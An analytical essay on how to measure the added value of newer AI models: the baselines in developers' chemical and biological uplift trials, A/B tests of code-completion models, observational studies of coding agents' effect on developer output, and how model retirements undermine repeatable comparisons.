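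Comparisons with other recent models already affect how models are tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 notes that the model does not advance the capability frontier set by larger ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

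Judging a new model by its own scores instead of repeating the trial saves a lot of experts' time, and a new trial for every minor release would be wasteful. But this assumes that how well a model performs by itself predicts how much it helps people, and Chang and colleagues found that it predicted this poorly for quiz questions. A model that scores no better by itself might explain its reasoning more clearly, and so help a novice more. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers urged Anthropic to scale up the evaluations that involve people and to work with third parties on independent risk assessments.

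The overall risk ratings have also risen slightly. With safeguards in place, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible" for Mythos Preview and "low but still not negligible" for Mythos 5. For new types of weapon, it rated the risk from Mythos 5 as low but higher than for any previous model. The change from "very low" to "low" may be only a change of wording, since Anthropic also described its analysis of known weapons as very similar to the earlier one. A numerical estimate would make it easier to tell whether the assessed risk had changed.

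### Which year to measure from

Developers can avoid the creeping comparison by using a *frozen baseline*, which doesn't move as models improve. Anthropic measures success in its trials against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, the year it first published its safety policy. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI considers whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021.

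OpenAI's baseline is 2021 and Anthropic's is 2023, so testing them requires different comparison arms. An internet-only group suits OpenAI's baseline fairly well because ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021. By the end of 2023, anyone could subscribe to GPT-4, so a literal test of Anthropic's baseline would use a weaker-model arm, in which the control group has a chatbot from that year. Anthropic's control groups had only the internet, so its trials may overstate uplift by the amount that a 2023 chatbot would have helped.

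A trial today could also err in the other direction and understate the uplift since 2023, because its control group may do better than one in 2023 would have. AI has spread through the internet since then, and people have grown used to chatbots. In the protocol trials, the control group's score rose from about 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial to 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial. The extra two days probably explain much of that rise, but a better internet could have contributed.

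Researchers could make trials easier to compare by including the same old model in each one, though this wouldn't recreate the conditions of 2023. An *open-weight* model, one that anybody can download and run, would suit this because no developer can update or withdraw it. If people with the old model scored 0.40 in one trial and 0.45 in the next, the rise would suggest that the participants or the conditions had changed. Ten people per trial would be too few to detect a change that small, so the old-model group would need to be larger than Anthropic's usual groups.

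A frozen baseline becomes less useful once every new model clearly exceeds it. Anthropic now assumes that its strongest models can significantly help people with basic training to produce known weapons, and it applies protections accordingly. Another comparison with a 2023 baseline would hardly affect that decision. The more serious threshold, which concerns new types of weapon, depends on whether a model can replace scarce human specialists. This standard is also fairly stable, because world-class expertise changes more slowly than software, but it's much harder to turn into a control group.

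Other frameworks leave more room for choosing a baseline. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its first threshold by the additional expected harm that could result from a model's help to people with low to medium resources. The threshold does not specify a baseline year, so the amount of additional harm depends on what evaluators assume those people would otherwise use.

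The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) normally requires developers who sign it to bring in independent outside evaluators, but they can skip this step if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. If a developer could keep replacing the reference with its latest release, small differences in safety might accumulate. The code also requires developers to decide whether each model's overall risk is acceptable, which should limit this accumulation.

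### The case for counting only the added risk

The main argument for a moving baseline is that a decision about a new model can affect only what happens afterwards. Suppose that 10% of attempts at a dangerous task would succeed with the internet alone, 30% with the best downloadable model and 33% with a new model. The new model adds 23 percentage points compared with the internet alone, but withholding it would lower the success rate by only 3 points, because people could still use the downloadable one. This difference is the new model's *marginal risk*.

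A comparison with no AI can also make the drawbacks of safeguards seem justified when they aren't. Anthropic released Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, with filters that send some biology questions to a weaker model. To launch sooner, it prioritized catching as many risky requests as possible and planned to make the filters more precise later. In the meantime, legitimate biologists lose some help. If equally good help with dangerous work were freely available elsewhere, that loss would bring almost no safety benefit.

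Developers might also be less willing to take precautions alone if it meant losing customers to a competitor that took none. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first has to confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

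The argument depends on what "available" means. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page, describes a model that only vetted organizations can use, so the model doesn't help an ordinary attacker. A model that refuses dangerous requests isn't equivalent to an equally capable one that answers them. A fair estimate of marginal risk would compare the new model, with its safeguards on, with whatever an attacker could actually use. Anthropic's trials measured what the models could do with the safeguards off, so they don't provide that estimate.

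The argument is also weaker when the existing model belongs to the same developer. Anthropic can restrict its own older models, but it can't recall a model that someone else has released for download. If it treats the availability of its older models as fixed, each past release becomes a reason to permit the next. The same can happen between companies if two developers take turns releasing models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, since both can truthfully describe their marginal risk as small.

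Even where marginal risk is the right measure, it's very hard to estimate with a trial. Researchers would need about 3,750 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 33%, but only about 46 to have the same chance with 10% and 33%. A developer that promised to hold back any model that a trial showed to be more dangerous than existing ones would hardly ever have to do so if it tested only ten people per arm.

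## Evidence from tools already in use

Most biology trials are too small to measure a modest increment, but software companies have plenty of users to test on. A company with a new model for its coding assistant usually gives it to a random share of users, or uses it for a random share of their requests, and keeps the current model for the rest. This *A/B test* has the same structure as a trial with a weaker-model arm, and nobody has to agree to work without AI.

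### Live tests of new models

GitHub Copilot has a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers to make it. In 2025, GitHub replaced the model behind this feature three times, each time after an A/B test against the model then in use. Cursor has a similar feature called Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain compared a new Tab model with the previous one in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

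| New model | Suggestions shown | Share of suggestions accepted | Number accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

The last column is the product of the other two, assuming the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown. Three of the four new models raised the acceptance rate by more than 20%, yet people accepted about as many suggestions as before. These models mostly stopped making suggestions that people would have rejected. That's an improvement, because bad suggestions interrupt people, and GitHub's users also hid suggestions less often. But it doesn't show that the models did more of the work, unless the accepted suggestions also became longer or more useful.

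A company can raise the acceptance rate without improving the suggestions at all. Jackson and colleagues explain this with a simplified version of how they train Tab. The model scores 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for making none. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected score for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

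The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Suppose a model has 100 possible suggestions, of which 50 have a 50% chance of acceptance and 50 have a 10% chance. If it shows them all, people accept 30 out of 100. If it hides the weaker half, they accept 25 out of 50. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50%, but people get less help.

In a live test, JetBrains, which makes programming software, hid unpromising code suggestions from some users with a filter. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that the filter improved the measures of suggestion quality but reduced the share of code that people wrote by accepting suggestions. Each group had between 62 and 151 people. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* likewise argues that an acceptance rate can be too high, and reports 25% to 75% more accepted code from a new model.

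Acceptance is also a poor guide to what happens to the code afterwards. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) points out that people often delete or rewrite suggestions they have accepted, and notes that Google and Meta had reported acceptance rates for their internal tools. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that pursuing acceptance can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code. By that measure, a new completion model did 20% better than the old one.

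The new completion model also responded 35% faster. A faster model can offer a suggestion before the programmer has typed the line, so people might keep more of its text even if its suggestions are no better. Other product tests have the same problem. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) describes an upgrade that combined a new model, a new filter and 13% better response times, and raised acceptance by 6%. When Cursor tested an improved version of its agent model, Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, but delays also fell by 10.3%. A company could separate the effects of speed and quality by giving a third group the new model with the old model's delay.

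Companies are also more likely to publish successes than failures. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidate models over the summer of 2025 before one was good enough to replace the May model, and it published detailed results only for that one. The results may be accurate for that model, but they are a poor guide to what a typical new model adds. Repeated testing can also produce false winners. If thirty candidates were no better than the current model and each was compared with it in a two-sided test at the 5% level, there would be about a 53% chance that at least one came out significantly ahead. GitHub's large changes are unlikely to be flukes of this kind, but a 2% improvement is harder to judge because the company gives neither the number of users nor the margins of error.

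### Three generations of coding tools

A/B tests like these measure how people respond to suggestions and edits, and stop well short of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's internal data on Copilot use. They studied three generations of tools:

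- autocomplete (Copilot in 2022)
- interactive agents, which edit files and run tests while the developer supervises (such as Claude Code)
- autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and return the result for review (such as OpenAI's Codex)

Developers save their changes in bundles called *commits*, propose adding them to a project through *pull requests*, and publish finished versions as *releases*. The increases 21 to 30 weeks after people adopted each tool were:

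| | Lines of code changed | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 34% | 72% | – |

The figures for autonomous agents cover only the agents' own work, as a percentage of what the developer produced before. These agents can't publish releases.

Both generations that could affect releases increased them far less than they increased the amount of code. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the later steps, in which people still have to review code, fit it together and decide what to publish. They describe each step with a formula that, with the values they estimated, becomes:

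G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

A is how many times as much material arrives from the previous step, and G is how many times as much comes out, if people put in no extra effort. Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many changed files. Applying it four more times, to get from files to releases, gives a 9% increase in releases, close to the measured 10%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the predicted increase to only 9.5%, so if the formula is right, a perfect autocomplete would hardly have increased releases any further.

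Interactive agents exceed that limit, perhaps because they also help with later steps, such as summarizing changes for a reviewer. But the formula has two values fitted to five results from a single tool, so it's more useful for explaining how a bottleneck works than for forecasting.

The 20% increase in releases also varied by tool. It was 29% for developers who adopted Claude Code, about 1% for GitHub's interactive agent, and 0% for Codex. The analysis of releases includes only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which leaves out most of the sample.

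Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in app stores rose but their total use did not. Monthly launches on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026. The total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months did not rise.

### How the matching works, and what could still bias it

Developers often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, so they might have produced more code anyway. To allow for this, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active and had made a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They chose the previous year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI privately. For each person, they divided weekly output by that person's average before the adoption date, and then calculated:

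effect = adopter's percentage change − matched developer's percentage change

If an adopter goes from 10 commits a week to 22 and the matched developer goes from 10 to 11, the effect is 120% − 10% = 110%.

The matching can't fully account for people's plans. Demirer and colleagues date the adoption of Claude Code from the first time someone saves an instruction file for it in a public project, which people may well do when they are starting something big. A pull request is a weaker sign of a busy period ahead. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a software-packaging tool unrelated to AI that also leaves a visible file. Its adopters made 23% more commits. A bias of that size would account for about a fifth of the effect of interactive agents, but nearly two-thirds of the effect of autocomplete. The bias could be smaller if Docker itself makes people more productive,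 or larger if people save ambitious projects for the newest AI tools.

Using the previous year creates a different weakness, because anything else that changed developers' activity between the two years could be mistaken for an effect of AI. The data also cover only public projects, so the method would record a gain if someone did the same amount of work but made more of it public.

Even if the effects are real, the percentages are easy to misread because they average each person's percentage change. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers, who made about 0.4 commits a week, and by 62% in the most active quarter, who made about 21 a week. Weighting the four quarters by output puts the increase in total commits at roughly 70% rather than 109%.

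### Why a generation is more than a model

Developers who moved from autocomplete to Claude Code got a newer model and software that could search a project, edit many files and test its own work. A better model inside the old autocomplete would not have added any of those abilities. Like the comparison between the two legal products, a comparison between these generations of tools therefore measures the combined effect of the model, the software around it and new ways of working.

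The comparison between agents and autocomplete also involves different people. Before adopting the tools, autocomplete users averaged about 18 commits a week and agent users about 6, and less active developers gained more from every tool. This difference in prior activity doesn't explain the whole difference in effect, since interactive agents also had about three times the effect of autocomplete among the most active quarter of developers.

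Demirer and colleagues add the effects of the three generations to get a 180% increase in commits. This is a chained comparison, because the autocomplete effect comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the other two from people who adopted agents in 2025. If the later group already used autocomplete, their baseline included its benefit, so the autocomplete effect should be multiplied by the combined effect of the other two: 1.36 × (1 + 1.09 + 0.34) = 3.30, an increase of 230%. Both totals assume that autocomplete helped the two groups equally.

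In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) found that autonomous agents sped up open-source projects less where developers already used AI editors than where they didn't. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 35%, even where the speed gains faded. The projects chose their own tools, but the result fits the general pattern that adding to the AI people already have has a smaller effect than giving them AI for the first time.

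### When a model arrives or disappears

In a *natural experiment*, an outside event changes people's tools for reasons unrelated to their work. A model release can serve as one, and Demirer and colleagues used several to analyse people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The tool's effect on their commits declined and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early autocomplete users, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. The researchers conclude that the effect of interactive agents grew more because of better models than because of practice.

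The timing is suggestive, but the data cover only about a month after the release of Opus 4.5. No comparison group kept using Claude Code with the older model, so other improvements to the product could have contributed.

Hua's study of developers who lost Claude Fable 5 did have such a comparison group, and it found no clear gain. When a US export-control order cut off the model in June 2026, its users mostly fell back on the weaker Opus 4.8. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout:

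effect of Fable 5 = change in merge rate among Fable 5 users − change among Opus 4.8 users

The 1.4-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Hua also studied ordinary upgrades earlier and later in 2026. Developers who switched to a new model merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't switch, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. The weekly number could have risen much further, unlike the share of pull requests merged.

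Hua contrasts these results with Merali's finding that a year of model progress cuts the time per task by about 8%. But the two may not conflict, because the upgrades within the Opus family came about two months apart, and 8% a year is only about 1.4% every two months, which is well inside Hua's interval.

The contrast with Demirer and colleagues is sharper, but Hua may have measured the effects too soon. The upgrade analysis covers one week before and one week after each release, and people had used Fable 5 for only three days before they lost it. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a study of developers at 500 companies using Cursor, from July 2025 to March 2026. When better models arrived, people first gave them more work of the same difficulty and turned to harder tasks only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, simple requests rose by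 22% and complex ones by 68%. The article describes no comparison group, and more requests don't necessarily mean more finished work. But if people take a month to change what they ask for, a comparison of adjacent weeks will miss much of the benefit.

Hua's data also show that comparing models without following the same people can be misleading. On seven days in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests made with Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those made with the stronger Fable 5. For the same developer and project, the difference shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant. The code's author made 95% of the merges Hua sampled, so a merge mostly shows that someone was satisfied with their own work.

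Some other natural experiments measure more than a change of model. LeadDev, a website for engineering managers, reported in 2025 on a study in which companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default. The study compared 24 organizations that used Cursor with eight that didn't, so the 39% reflects a new way of working as well as any change of model.

Hua also cites a study in which contributions to Python software packages rose after what Hua calls a model upgrade to Copilot in June 2022. But Demirer and colleagues say that GitHub launched Copilot that month and that they know of no update to its model before February 2023. The study may therefore have measured the effect of getting an AI tool rather than the effect of getting a better one.

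Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 also tested the effect of access, and researchers drew different conclusions from it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that software releases fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban, while total activity on GitHub did not change. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found no systematic effect on experienced developers' total output, but less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. In Bonabi, Bana and colleagues' *Beyond Code* (2025), productivity fell during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. An outside event like this takes the choice of tool away from users, but researchers still have to decide whom to compare, what to measure and for how long.

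### Checking against the randomized trials

The best randomized check on Demirer and colleagues' method is Cui, Demirer and colleagues' *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2026), which shares two authors with their paper. It combined three company trials, covering 4,867 developers in total, and found that access to autocomplete increased completed tasks by 26%. Demirer and colleagues consider this consistent with the 36% increase in commits.

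The results agree, but the trials are too imprecise to make this a strong test. Their standard error of 10.3 points implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. According to Hua, field trials like this one usually count pull requests, for which the matching method gave an increase of 11%, also inside the interval. The trials are therefore consistent with the matching method being roughly right or off by a factor of two.

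For agents, the two kinds of evidence differ more. In METR's first trial, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In its second, METR estimated that AI saved returning developers 18% of their time, which would let them do 22% more work in the same hours (1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22). That is close to the 20% increase in releases but far below the 109% increase in commits. Developers can make more commits without finishing tasks faster if they work longer hours, start more projects or save their changes more often. METR's participants also knew their projects well, whereas the biggest percentage gains in the GitHub data came from people who had been making less than one commit a week.

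Randomized trials are better for testing whether a tool caused a change on a given set of tasks. Records of ordinary work can show what trials with fixed tasks miss, such as people taking on harder projects or producing code that nobody uses. The Stanford trial should give a cleaner estimate of what larger models add in a day, but it can't show what people would do with them after two months.

Product companies could measure both by extending the tests they already run. They would have to randomize people instead of requests, keep some of them on the old model for several months and count the work that others accept or use. This would take a large sample because output varies widely between developers. If the standard deviation of weekly pull requests is three times the average, detecting a 2% increase takes about 350,000 people per arm, by the formula used for the office trial. Adjusting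 for each person's earlier output would reduce that number considerably, but few organizations other than these companies could recruit enough people.

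## How quickly the baseline model goes out of date

A software company can keep an old model running for as long as its own test lasts. Most other researchers rent their weaker model from a developer, and it can go out of date before they publish. People may switch to something better, so the comparison no longer matches a choice anyone faces. The developer may withdraw the model, so nobody can run the baseline arm again. The developer may also redirect requests for the old model to a different one, which changes the baseline arm mid-trial.

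### How long a model stays current

Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's list of models and their retirement dates, gives a good picture of the pace. For current models, the list includes the earliest possible retirement date, which falls a year after release. Together with the dates in older models' names, this gives the following timeline:

| Model line | Releases in 2025 | Releases in 2026 |
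|---|---|---|
| Haiku (small) | October | October |
| Sonnet (medium) | February, May, September | February, June, September |
| Opus (large) | May, August, November | February, April, May, July, September |
| Fable (most capable) | – | June, September, November |

In 2026, a new Opus model remained the latest for about two months on average, whereas Haiku 4.5 was the latest Haiku for almost a year. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5 in its *Deprecations*, and by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol.

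A new release can change which model people use that same day. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), the model became the default for free and Pro users when it came out on 30 June. Anthropic also described its performance as close to that of Opus 4.8, released a month earlier. A trial comparing the latest Sonnet with the latest Opus would therefore have measured a smaller difference in early July than in early June. Staff at an office with a year-long contract for an older model might not have noticed the release, and that model would still have been the right baseline for them.

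The dates of three trials show how this pace compares with the pace of research:

| Trial | People took part | Next version came out | Results appeared | Developer withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work with o1-preview | October–November 2024 | December 2024 | By 2025, then as an article in 2026 | July 2025 |
| Merali's office tasks, with GPT-5 as the newest model | Until at least August 2025 | November 2025 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
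| Stanford coding trial with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | August 2026 | September–October 2026 | – | No date set |

In both trials with results, the next version of the model came out before the results did. By the time the legal article appeared, readers could no longer use o1-preview through OpenAI's standard service. Merali posted the paper quickly, within five months of GPT-5's release, but OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5's withdrawal for two weeks before the paper's first anniversary.

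The registry entry for the Stanford trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, names the three Claude models without version numbers. If participants had the latest versions, Opus was two weeks old at the time of the trial, Sonnet five weeks and Haiku almost ten months. The weaker arm's model would then have been older as well as smaller, so the difference between arms would partly reflect progress made between October 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic had released successors to all three models within two months of the trial.

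### Ten times the task length, but not ten times the work

METR measures progress with a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time when working alone. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A baseline's lag behind the leading models is then:

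ratio of time horizons = 2^(age in months ÷ 3.6)

If the baseline was a leading model when it came out, the ratio is about 1.5 after two months, 10 after 12 months, and about 22 after 16 months, which is GPT-5's age when OpenAI withdraws it.

The tenfold yearly figure seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would put yearly growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, also estimated tenfold growth a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

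People with the newer model won't get ten times as much done, because a time horizon measures which tasks a model can complete, not how much time it saves. Suppose an old model has a horizon of one hour and a new one has a horizon of ten. On a one-hour report, the old model succeeds 50% of the time and the new one perhaps 85%. An employee spends 10 minutes asking for the report and checking it, and writes it by hand in 60 minutes if the model has failed. The average time is then:

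- old model: 10 + 0.50 × 60 = 40 minutes
- new model: 10 + 0.15 × 60 = 19 minutes

The horizon is ten times as long, but the employee's time falls by only about half.

Longer tasks don't necessarily benefit more. On a ten-hour project, the old model might succeed 15% of the time and the new one 50%. If asking and checking take 30 minutes, the average time per project falls from 9 hours to 5.5, a saving of 39%. The gain could be much larger if people used the new model for projects they would never have attempted by hand.

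Merali's results suggest that the real relationship is weaker still. METR earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, which is a little more than threefold growth a year. In Merali's experiment, the time people took on tasks fell by only about 8% a year, and that figure is probably too high.

The same ratio between two models' time horizons can also mean different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A baseline with a tenth of the newest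 model's horizon could be much further behind in one trial than in another.

METR's tasks are also mostly in software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Writing a market report is one such task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A year-old baseline may therefore be less outdated for office work than for programming.

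### Models that researchers can no longer use

Developers withdraw most models while the research on them is still recent:

| Model | In service | Months | Trials that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 – February 2026 | 12 | METR's first coding trial, biology protocols |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 – June 2026 | 13 | Biology plans and protocols |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 – January 2027 | 14 | Biology protocols, Project Deal |
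| GPT-5 | August 2025 – December 2026 | 16 | Merali's office tasks, Morabito and colleagues' writing tasks |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 – January 2027 | 29 | Quizzes and coding, with this or another version |

Google keeps to a similar schedule. It retired versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash exactly a year after releasing them. *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese-language version of its retirement list, lists June 2025 as the release date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and June 2026 as its earliest shutdown date.

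Several other experiments can't be repeated through the developer's standard service either. OpenAI shut down DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in May 2026, so researchers can no longer run new prompts on the two image generators that Jahani and colleagues compared. OpenAI also set 23 October 2026 as the last day for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the original GPT-4.

A withdrawn model may still be available elsewhere. Anthropic's retirement dates apply to the platforms it operates, while Amazon Bedrock and the version of Google Cloud that Google manages set their own. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to a customer who wants to keep using a model after its shutdown date, though a university team might not be able to afford it.

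Researchers may get little warning before a model is retired. Anthropic used to promise at least six months' notice in its *Model Deprecations* policy, but now promises at least 60 days. OpenAI normally promises six months for generally available models, but gave only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It may retire "preview" models, such as o1-preview, with as little as two weeks' notice. Sixty days is enough to finish a short trial already running, but probably not to find funding, get ethical approval and recruit people for a new one.

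A new team can also be refused access to a model while the original team can still use it. In a post titled *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a user of Google's developer forum complains that this contradicts the official shutdown date of 16 October 2026. If Google was refusing new customers, researchers who had run a trial with Gemini 2.5 Pro could have repeated it, but researchers without an existing account could not have done so to check the results.

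### What keeping the weights does for researchers

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise, quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, covers every publicly released model and any model in significant internal use from then on.

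Preserving a model's weights makes a future rerun possible, but it doesn't give researchers access to the model. Anthropic says it doesn't keep every model available because the cost and complexity of doing so rise roughly in proportion to the number of models, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*. It hopes to make past models available again but has set no date. On its retirement list, Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies.

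Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it in January 2026, but paying users can still use it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. *Economics of Claude 3 inference*, another LessWrong post, says researchers can also apply for access through a programme in which Anthropic's staff review their project. Either route is much better than no access, but a subscription provides the model inside Anthropic's own app, which may use different instructions and tools from those in the original trial. The application process also lets Anthropic decide who can check research on its products.

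Anthropic ran many of the biology trials with helpful-only versions that it never released publicly. Its promise to keep models covers these versions only if they were in significant internal use. Anthropic may well have kept them anyway, but outside researchers can't assume so.

### One name, different models

Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) reports that Google chose to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 to newer models instead of returning an error message, as happens when a model is withdrawn. From 1 December 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash answers requests addressed to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answers those addressed to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requests with certain outdated settings fail, but others get a normal answer from the new model. Google charges the new model's rates, so researchers who missed the announcement might first notice the change on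 their bill.

Suppose an unannounced substitute replaces the old model halfway through the office trial. Employees take 45 minutes with the old model, 43 with the substitute and 42 with the new model. The weaker-model arm then averages 44 minutes, and the measured difference falls from 3 minutes to 2. With 698 people per arm, the chance of detecting it falls from 80% to about 46%. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but the baseline now mixes two models. If the researchers know the date of the switch, they can analyse the two periods separately, although each half alone would have only about a 51% chance of detecting a 3-minute difference.

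The substitute won't necessarily be better at the task. In *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), another thread on Google's forum, one developer reports that Gemini 3 Flash did worse on an internal benchmark even after changes to the prompts. A second found that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite didn't come close to the old model. Both had built products around Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their complaints are weak evidence about the models in general. But a trial is also built around particular tasks, and switching to a newer model could lower the performance of its weaker arm.

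Model names can be ambiguous even without rerouting. OpenAI lists three dated versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024. If a paper gives the model's name only as "GPT-4o", readers have to guess which dated version participants used, or whether they used the version in ChatGPT, which OpenAI offered to developers under an undated name. The safety filters and standing instructions around a model can also change.

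### Keeping a baseline usable

Researchers can be sure of keeping access to a model only if they have their own copy, which open weights allow. Anyone with a copy can still run Llama-3.1-8B, the weaker model in Chang and colleagues' quiz, but OpenAI will withdraw the last versions of the stronger one, GPT-4o, in January 2027. Similarly, researchers can keep copies of the CodeLlama models that Mozannar and colleagues tested, but not of GPT-3.5, which they also tested.

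The researchers have to pay for computers and for someone to run the model, and they may need to adjust its speed to match a commercial model. They also have to keep its settings and the surrounding software, because the weights alone don't reproduce the assistant that people used. The bigger problem is that few employees would choose Llama-3.1-8B today, so comparing it with a new model is little help in deciding whether to buy an upgrade. The comparison is more useful for measuring progress over several years, as a frozen baseline is in safety policy.

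Researchers can easily pin the baseline model by requesting a dated version instead of a general name, and by recording the date and settings of every session. This prevents accidental changes for as long as the developer offers that version. The developer can still retire it, and this risk is greater for a weaker-model arm because older models are usually closer to retirement. A team that started in early December 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5 as its baseline would have about seven weeks before the model was retired.

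A small model from the current generation usually lasts longer. Anthropic has promised to keep Haiku 5.5 available until at least October 2027. However, the trial would then measure the benefit of a larger model instead of a newer one. An older small model can still be risky. Haiku 4.5, probably the weaker model in the Stanford trial, has passed its earliest possible retirement date, so Anthropic could withdraw it with 60 days' notice.

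If a trial has to run longer than its baseline model will be available, the researchers can register a rule for choosing the replacement before the trial starts. This stops them from waiting to see which substitute would give the largest increment. The rule has to be precise, because "use the developer's recommended replacement" would have meant GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6.1 Sol for a trial with GPT-5, depending on when the researchers looked. A better rule would name the list of recommended replacements and the date to check it, and would switch everyone in the weaker-model arm on the same day.

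The rule is easy to write, but using it splits the trial into two smaller ones with different baselines. The researchers should first test the substitute on a few of their tasks, since the model a developer recommends may not perform similarly to the one it replaces. If the substitute is as good as the stronger model, stopping early and reporting a smaller trial may be better than continuing with two nearly identical arms.

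Repeated trials can instead overlap, with this year's stronger model serving as next year's weaker one. Each trial then measures one increment, and the increments can be added. Suppose two office trials each have 698 people per arm and find an increment of 3 minutes. The estimated total is 6 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 minutes either way. This design needs no extra arm, but the sum is valid only if the first increment still applies to the people in the second trial.

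To check that assumption, the researchers would have to include both of the first trial's models in the second trial and add the newest model as a third arm, which would raise the second trial's size from 1,396 people to 2,094. Even with arms of this size, a change in the old increment would be statistically significant only if it were about 3 minutes, as large as the increment itself. A model that stays in service for 12 to 16 months may also be available for only one repeat.

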